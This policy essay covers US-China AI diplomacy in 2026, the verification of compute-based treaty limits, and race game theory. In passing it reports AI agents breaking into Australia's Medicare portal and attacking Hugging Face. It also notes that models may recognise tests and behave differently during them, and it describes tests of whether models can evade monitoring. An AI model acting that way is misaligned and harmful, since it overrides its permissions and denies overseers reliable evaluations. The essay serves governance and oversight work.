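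In July 2025 the United States and China both published plans for AI. The American plan was titled *Winning the Race*, while the Chinese plan, issued through a conference in Shanghai, called for global cooperation. According to a comparison of the plans on Just Security, a website about law and security policy, China presents itself as a champion of multilateralism in response to American export controls. The comparison also found that the two countries' AI policies were becoming more alike in several ways despite the rhetoric.

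Each country has since built its own group of partners. The American one, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and other inputs to AI, and had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. At a Brookings discussion that month, experts pointed out that no Western country and few African ones had joined the Chinese organisation. They described it as more an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They were also unsure what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public roadmap. Both groups promise their members growth or access to technology, but neither limits which AI models anyone may train.

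The UN has a broader membership but little power over either country. In 2025 its General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. During the UN's consultations, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while almost every other group ranked safety first. This suggests that the two leading powers are not alone in putting access ahead of limits.

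Several Brookings experts thought Geneva had gone fairly well. The panel's report covered safety and security as well as development, and the meeting gave poorer countries a real chance to shape the discussion. Others found the talks abstract. The panel's mandate lasts three years, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue meeting. The experts doubted that the UN would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

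### The September agreement

Cooperation on incidents did come in September, but directly between the U.S. and Chinese governments. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had already met in Beijing in May. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found only a few deals there related to science and technology. In the months before the meeting, the two governments had already been easing tensions, with the United States loosening controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspending its export controls on rare earths until November 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives a more hopeful account, in which the meeting made the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026),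 from a conservative American think tank, concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future talks would be about limiting risks.

That was a fair forecast of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Negotiators had discussed AI the weekend before, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Berkowitz reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, focused in those talks on creating a channel for reporting incidents.

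The two governments then announced two measures in separate statements. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The measures were a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The statements match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not imply that the talks cover only systems far more capable than people. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both measures. Chinese officials later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important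 pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

Both measures require very little. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents is much more precise. It applies to accidents that could spread significant radiation across a border, and it requires a state to immediately report the accident's time, place and nature. The AI channel also links only two countries, so it would not have helped Australia learn that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal.

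Trump did not soften his position on regulation to get this agreement. During the visit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi, by contrast, said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cites analysts who valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

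### What was agreed at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology.

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it describes no specific safety mechanism. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasts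 the two leaders' approaches. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua does not indicate that Trump agreed, and the appeal it reports includes neither inspections nor a limit on training.

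The clearest new result concerns military AI. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI, so the claim rests on the American side.

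Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. In the words quoted above, it covers any military decision. Later in the interview he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a drone could choose and attack a single target by itself, as long as a person had started the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It may still be an advance on the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the Chinese government understands it as Bessent does, it covers much more than nuclear weapons.

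BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Xinhua nor Reuters mentions it, though Reuters says the military understanding includes unspecified "other safeguards", which could be the source of the report. BigGo Finance, which summarises financial news, also says the leaders agreed to keep their trade truce, whereas Reuters expected the truce to be settled at a later meeting. The guardrails are best treated as unconfirmed. Xinhua and Reuters also don't mention the sharing of testing methods that Bessent had hoped for.

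On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The rules departed from Washington's earlier easing of controls, although China could still buy the H200 under licence. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts thought the new curbs could strain a fragile détente.

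Export controls on chips help to explain why it is hard to win support in Washington for a mutual limit. A government that can slow its rival's AI development in this way has less reason to accept a limit on its own development. Beijing may see American talk of limits as an extension of those controls. Yet Bessent also said that China's attempt to build its own chips was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, which weakens the claim that it can't risk doing so. He responds that the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks.

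### Agreement between rivals that keep spending

The United States and China, the two largest spenders, set up a dialogue in 2026, promised an incident channel and, if Bessent is right, reached an understanding on military AI. They did so in a year when American hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose by about 87%. This is evidence against the pessimists' view, because the two countries should have moved further apart if spending made all agreement impossible.

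The reply works against anyone who thinks rivals cannot cooperate on AI at all, but few serious versions of the argument go that far. Wilkinson and colleagues expected limited cooperation and recommended a back-channel. Neither government gave up much, either. A country can talk, report accidents and keep a person in charge of major attacks while its companies build as many data centres as they like. Bessent made the same distinction when he said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Rivals have good reason to agree on such measures, because each would suffer from a misunderstanding or a runaway system in the other's country. A ceiling on training is different because it would require both to give up some of the advantage they are competing for.

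It is also unclear how much of the governments' caution comes from the money. The United States has also withdrawn from climate agreements and the World Health Organization, where AI investment was not at stake. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reports that a three-way meeting in Shenzhen with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, ended with equally vague language about nuclear risks and no specific steps. Some of the resistance to AI rules probably reflects a wider dislike of binding commitments, and would remain if the spending fell.

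China's position is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It spends much less than the United States and asks for more international rules, which fits the spending argument. But a country that is behind has reason to favour rules that slow the leader, whatever it spends. Xi could offer inspections to show that he wants more than to slow the United States, but Wilkinson and colleagues expect China to refuse them.

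AI incidents may well have helped produce the September agreement. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and ChinaTechNews describes the agreement as following weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. But the two governments had also been repairing their relations since late 2025, and they agreed on trade and military communications during the same visit. Almost any agreement on AI will now follow some alarming incident, so the order of events is weak evidence that the incident caused the agreement.

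The steps taken in 2025 and 2026 are best described as early ones that required little of either government. They do not show that binding limits are impossible, because published accounts of these meetings contain no sign that either government offered the other a specific limit on training with a way to check it. But such steps need not lead to more demanding ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks after agreeing on their hotline in June 1963, but they had been negotiating about tests for years, and other countries could detect many of the banned explosions from a distance.

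Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A sensible next step would be to list the incidents that each side must report and set a deadline for reporting them. This would cost the companies almost nothing and would not require anyone to inspect a model. If the two governments cannot manage even that, the pessimists' case will be much stronger.

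## The view that expensive AI is easier to oversee

Some people who work on verification think that heavy spending on AI makes cheating on an agreement easier to catch. If they are right, this weakens the argument that binding rules are unachievable, which depends heavily on cheating being hard to catch. If frontier AI needs huge sites, specialised chips and as much electricity as a city, few organisations can build it, and outsiders can find the ones that do. A country that wanted to break an agreement would have to hide a very large operation.

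Scher, Abecassis and colleagues base a draft treaty on this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) describes how the same logic works within one country. Training ever larger models takes scarce chips and energy, so regulators can trace those resources to the companies using them and roughly predict how capable a model will be from what went into it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise think governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

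The high price of AI helps outsiders find out who has the chips, but does much less to reveal what the chips are doing.

### Counting along the supply chain

Chipmakers make AI chips with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. It ships roughly 50 a year, at around $200 million or more each. An inspector could list all of these machines and check that each is where its owner says it is. But the list would not cover the machines that make most of China's own AI chips. Export controls stop ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei on older machines, by printing some layers several times. Far more of these older machines are in use, and most of them make chips unrelated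 to AI.

Fabrication is almost as concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, and SMIC is the main Chinese producer. An inspector at these factories could count wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. A wafer has room for about 60 pieces of the size Nvidia uses, and each Nvidia B200 chip needs two of these pieces, so 10,000 wafers yield at most about 300,000 B200s.

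Memory deliveries provide a second count to check against reported chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, though the Chinese company CXMT is trying to catch up. Each B200 uses eight stacks. If a company reports making 300,000 B200s but its suppliers delivered 3.2 million stacks, it has enough memory for another 100,000.

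Chips are harder to count once they leave the factory. Hyperscalers and AI developers own or rent most of the large data centres, where an inspector could count chips, racks and network cables, but a server with eight chips is small enough to move in a van. Chips are tracked so poorly after sale that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, could only estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

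Utilities and grid operators control most of the electricity for AI data centers, though some developers now run their own gas turbines. An Nvidia B200 chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so a one-gigawatt site can run about half a million. Inspectors can therefore use meter readings to estimate the maximum number of chips a site is running. They cannot tell from these whether a building runs AI or ordinary cloud services, and a government that controls its own grid could falsify the readings.

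The easiest places to count are thus in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. This suits American export controls better than a treaty. China would have little reason to trust counts from partners of the United States, and the United States would want inspectors inside SMIC's factories. As China makes more chips, more of the counting would have to happen there.

### From a declaration to a running cluster

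Checking would probably begin with each government declaring its chip factories, its large data centres, the chips in them and any training run above an agreed size. A country might declare, for example, ten sites with 400,000 chips like the B200. A declaration proves little by itself, but it gives inspectors specific claims to check. Governments could ask companies for this information now. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and data centres capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

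They could then compare it with a chip register, which would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. If the register shows that 450,000 chips were delivered to the country, the missing 50,000 may have broken down or gone abroad, or they may be running undetected. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, but nobody has yet set one up. Outsiders can already estimate the total stock. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* uses chip sales to estimate that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, but sales figures do not show where each chip ended up.

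Registering new chips would mostly be bookkeeping. Finding the millions already sold would be much harder. Scher and colleagues propose finding these through supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence agencies, police and whistleblowers. A chip's response time could also help to verify its location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of it. Nvidia has developed optional software for this kind of check. Krueger wanted governments to track chips partly so that they could recall them, according to openparliament.ca.

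Satellite pictures and power data could narrow the search for the missing 50,000 chips, which would need about 100 megawatts. Commercial satellites already take pictures often enough to follow the construction of a large data centre, and analysts can estimate its power use from the cooling equipment on the roof. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, published aerial pictures of 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, and thermal images suggested that 33 were running. But the group knew where to look, and a one-megawatt cluster inside an ordinary factory would be far harder to spot.

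Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, compare serial numbers with the register and look for cables leading to undeclared equipment. They would also need the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. None of this requires new technology, and inspectors already do similar work under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The obstacle is getting states to consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

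The hardest step is checking what a cluster is computing. Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing training from running finished models. Training often uses thousands of chips that work in step and exchange large amounts of data, so network traffic and swings in power use offer clues. A developer who knew what inspectors were looking for could disguise both. If the company let them, inspectors could also read its logs and question its engineers, but logs can be false.

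Stronger methods are still at the research stage. In one that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the developer saves snapshots of the model at intervals during training. An inspector picks an interval at random, reruns that part of the training and checks that it leads from one snapshot to the next. This shows that the declared run took place. To rule out an undeclared run, the inspector must also account for what the chips did the rest of the time.

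Aarne and Petrie propose giving each AI chip a second processor that could confirm what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. A protective case would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Rival states would first have to trust the design. They could develop it together, or each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two security processors might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

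They would also have testers take apart a random sample of finished devices. If testers sample a share *p* of all devices and a cheat slips in *n* bad ones, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad device is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If inspectors sample one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad devices, but only a 10% chance if there are 100. Sampling at that rate may be good enough to detect a large secret training run, which needs thousands of chips. It is poor protection against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to copy a finished model out of the system.

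Governments could already find most large clusters and count the chips in them, given enough access. They cannot yet confirm what a rival's cluster is computing without sending people to watch it or seeing information the rival wants to keep secret. Scher and colleagues accept this. Until chips can do more of the checking, they would give inspectors continuous physical access, which is much more than either Washington or Beijing has offered.

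### When the same model gets cheaper

The main objection is that the capabilities of frontier AI may not stay expensive to reach. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, improves when researchers find better training methods or data. Each improvement lets a smaller cluster do what previously required a large one, and inspectors who watch only the large sites will miss the smaller cluster.

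Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019, developers could match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the compute. Efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

Language models seem to have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

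$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same method, so differences between them should come from compute. They then worked out how quickly *b* had risen among the most capable models. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of

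$$e^{\Delta b/k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

At that rate, if the price of compute stays the same, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $167 million after one year, $28 million after two and $4.6 million after three.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because estimates of *k* differ between Llama generations. The second generation alone implies fourfold and the third twentyfold, though they trust the third less. They also get about ninefold when they follow the most efficient models over time instead of the most capable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an older estimate of about threefold.

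| Efficiency gain per year | Cost today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate) | $1 billion | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | $1 billion | $167 million | $28 million | $4.6 million |
| 9-fold (Ho and colleagues, most efficient models) | $1 billion | $111 million | $12 million | $1.4 million |
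| 20-fold (Ho and colleagues, third Llama generation only) | $1 billion | $50 million | $2.5 million | $0.1 million |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a billion-dollar run would become affordable for a medium-sized company in three years. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, which would reduce the cost after three years in the sixfold case from $4.6 million to about $2.1 million.

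Other estimates fall well outside this table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from better core learning algorithms at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, and attributes other progress to causes such as training small models on the output of large ones. If that is right, a secret project would gain less from published algorithms than the sixfold figure suggests, and more from access to another company's model. At the other extreme, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at how little compute followers need to match an existing model. A critic objected that the result depends on models whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor algorithms, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

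All these figures describe the cost of matching a fixed level of capability. By 2029 a model as good as today's best might cost $4.6 million, but frontier models could still cost billions. How much the falling cost matters depends on the danger. If today's models can help someone make a biological weapon, a $4.6 million equivalent will be just as helpful in 2029, when far more people can afford one. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence has more reason to watch the leading developers, who still spend the most and are likely to build it first.

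The estimates also cover only the final training run, not the failed experiments that led to the better algorithm or the larger models that may have produced the training data for that run. Heavy investment pays for much of that work, so the spending that makes the leading developers easy to find also makes AI cheaper for those who follow them.

### Under 10^26 operations

This problem also affects models at the frontier. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* showing that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). These included some that advanced the frontier, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also reports. Many took considerably fewer operations, and outsiders' guesses had typically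 been too high.

The figure matters because 10^26 operations is a common compute threshold. Biden's order used it, and so do California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. A rule that applied only to models above 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. It might still have applied to Anthropic's largest ones, but a company could then have to give regulators a safety report on one model and not on a smaller one that was nearly as capable.

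A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict each year as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency increases sixfold a year, a developer in December 2029 could use just under 10^26 operations to build a model that would take about 2 × 10^28 operations with today's methods.

Such a run can also be hard for inspectors to detect. A B200 chip can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at a common level of precision. At an average of 40% of that speed, about 14,000 B200s could complete 10^26 operations in three months. They would draw roughly 29 megawatts, or 3% of the power of a one-gigawatt site. The whole site could finish the same run in under three days, so an inspector who visited once a month might miss it. The chips smuggled into China in 2024 may have had several times the computing power needed for such a run.

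Kaplan's figures quickly reached people who design slowdown agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figures really bad news for most proposals that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models did not necessarily include the strongest. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 might have taken about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that matching it with the latest methods would still take about 10^26.

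Nesov is right about what Kaplan claimed, but the gap he describes would shrink quickly. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, the compute needed for a given model falls by two thirds in about seven months. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. A treaty that took three years to negotiate could not safely rely on the gap.

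In early 2025, Caputo expected these thresholds to weaken for a different reason. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, seemed to be running out of data, and Caputo thought companies would turn to methods that the thresholds did not capture. Companies did turn to them, but pretraining did not stall. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, an independent group that tests AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The thresholds still weakened, partly because developers got more out of each computing operation.

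Large clusters still matter. Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error. A developer whose final training run uses only 3% of a large site may still need the rest for the research that shows how to do that run.

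### What a rule could measure instead

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. With algorithms improving sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^25 after about 15 months and to 10^24 after about 31. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the US threshold to be lowered to 10^25, according to 机器之心.

A lower compute threshold covers smaller developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks adds that this is about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models and would give well-funded laboratories an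 edge. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the comparison, since some models that pushed the frontier evidently used less than a tenth of the compute Sacks assumes. But each reduction in the threshold strengthens his complaint about small companies and adds to the strain on inspectors. About 1,400 B200 chips can complete 10^25 operations in three months, and about 140 can complete 10^24.

Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Two older models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, already used four or five times the upper limit. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need around five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the chip limit leaves a wide margin, but it would also cover many university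 laboratories.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, since even these limits would otherwise become less effective over time. This addresses the cause of the problem, but it bans some scientific work. It is also much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because an algorithm can be a few lines of code, which satellites can't detect.

Another option is to regulate models by what they can do rather than by the compute used to train them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each company would stay above a given loss until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and developers can measure it early. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't capture anything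 a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests, where o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse without harming the product.

Anthropic would combine loss with tests of the finished model, including whether it can evade monitoring and how much of the company's research it does. These tests are closer to what regulators care about, but they need access to models that companies keep private. In November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the tests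 are also getting less reliable. A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The tests also take place after training, which would have been too late for the Medicare portal.

Company size is easier to measure than capability. SB 53 already imposes stricter duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would use research spending instead. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to a developer that had spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Auditors can check spending in a company's accounts, and a rule like this would largely answer Sacks's complaint about startups. It would also keep working when the leading developers' training runs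 got smaller, as long as their budgets didn't shrink.

A rule based on spending exempts small developers, however capable their models become. If a follower can copy a billion-dollar model for $28 million two years later, the rule will not cover the copy. It is also harder to apply abroad, because a military laboratory publishes no accounts and a company with state backing could spread its spending across several firms.

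The remaining reply is to monitor all the compute a developer uses for research, instead of single training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and that an independent auditor check these disclosures. The companies would then shift compute from making models more capable to serving customers and studying safety. In the paper's illustration, the share for capabilities falls from 66% to 20% and the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by a year.

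Auditing how developers allocate their compute holds up best against Kaplan's findings, because it again checks something large and expensive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. However, getting voluntary figures from a company that supports a slowdown is much easier than auditing a rival state.

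The audits would have to be intrusive. Companies would log every job on their chips, with details such as the user, the model and the data. In their fuller version, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors would also have to decide which work counts as making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and would rather restrict some harmless work than let useful capability research through. They note that counting everything a company does would be simplest, but would prevent the company from using its spare compute for safety research.

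Even a perfect audit would cover only the companies that took part. A later developer with a few hundred unregistered chips and a published algorithm would not appear in any of the accounts, so governments would have to find it by tracking the chips.

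## Whether states gain by racing

Even perfect monitoring would do little for an agreement between two states if each preferred to race whatever the other did. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma think the United States and China are in that position. In the original dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if they both stay silent than if they both betray each other.

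In a trust game, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the danger of a race to superintelligence makes it fit the trust game better than the prisoner's dilemma. States in a trust game mainly need to reassure one another, whereas states in a prisoner's dilemma also need to make cheating less rewarding.

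### A worked example

Suppose two equally capable states compete for a prize with an illustrative value of 100. Each can race or hold back. Holding back means developing AI slowly and carefully, which delays the prize without giving it up. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 50. A state that races alone takes all 100.

Racing may also cause a catastrophe that costs each state *L*. (In the earlier example about cheating, *L* was a penalty.) The probability of catastrophe is 0.15 if one state races, 0.20 if both do and zero if neither does. One state's expected payoffs are then:

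| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 50 | −0.15*L* |
| State races | 100 − 0.15*L* | 50 − 0.20*L* |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when

$$100-0.15L>50, \quad\text{so}\quad L<\frac{50}{0.15}\approx 333$$

If the rival races, racing is better when

$$50-0.20L>-0.15L, \quad\text{so}\quad L<\frac{50}{0.05}=1{,}000$$

The potential catastrophe must be much worse to deter a state from racing when its rival is already racing, because most of the risk already exists. Joining the race adds only five percentage points to that risk and restores the state's even chance of winning the prize.

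The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *L* is below 333 and a trust game when it is between 333 and 1,000. Above 1,000, each state holds back whatever the other does. One value from each range shows the difference:

| *L* | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 70 | −30 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 600 | 50 | 10 | −90 | −70 | Trust game |
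| 1,200 | 50 | −80 | −180 | −190 | Mutual restraint |

In the trust game, a state's choice depends on how confident it is in its rival. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

$$q>\frac{500}{L}-\frac{1}{2}$$

When the loss from a catastrophe, *L*, is 400, a state needs to be 75% sure that its rival will hold back for restraint to be worthwhile. The required confidence falls to 33% when *L* is 600 and 6% when it is 900. Inspections can raise a state's confidence in its rival's restraint, and they matter most when the catastrophe is only just bad enough to justify it.

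### Three effects of investment

Heavy investment may mean that states expect a larger prize. If the prize doubles to 200, both thresholds double, to 667 and 2,000. States that would lose 600 in a catastrophe then move from a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. States that would lose 800 stay in a trust game, but the confidence each needs in the other rises from 12.5% to 75%.

But a state's temptation to race depends on the gap between winning and losing, which spending measures poorly. Suppose the technology is still worth 100 in total, but the winner gets 70 and the loser 30. Racing alone then gains a state only 20, and the thresholds fall to 133 and 400. Investors could reasonably put hundreds of billions of dollars into a technology that makes every country richer, so their spending is weak evidence that the first country to develop it could dominate the others.

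Money already spent should not affect a rational choice, because stopping doesn't bring it back. Economists call this a sunk cost. But past spending does reduce what it costs to continue. Suppose racing costs a state 20 more than holding back, and it pays most of that early on, for chips and buildings:

| Extra cost of racing still to pay | Prisoner's dilemma when *L* is below | Mutual restraint when *L* is above |
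|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 600 |
| 5 | 300 | 900 |
| 0 | 333 | 1,000 |

If *L* is 250, a state that has built nothing would hold back as long as its rival did. Once it has paid 15 of the 20, it would race whatever its rival did. Finishing costs less than starting, so this is not the sunk cost fallacy. Contracts that a company cannot cancel have the same effect, since it must pay whether or not it races. The effect fades as chips age, unless the company keeps buying new ones.

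Chips that a developer already owns can also reduce how much it loses by slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies whose computing capacity doubles every six months regardless of how much of it they use for research. A company that halves the share of capacity it uses to make models more capable, from 50% to 25%, takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. But the chips remain if an agreement fails. Aarne and Petrie warn that under an agreement that only monitors chips, states could immediately use them for forbidden work.

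Restraint would save future spending, which weakens the incentive to race, whereas a larger prize strengthens it. In the table, a state that still has the full 20 to pay is in a prisoner's dilemma only if *L* is below 200, compared with 333 if racing costs nothing extra. However, American companies pay most of the cost of AI, and their government may not count the saving as its own. A limit on training might also save little if companies kept building data centres to serve customers.

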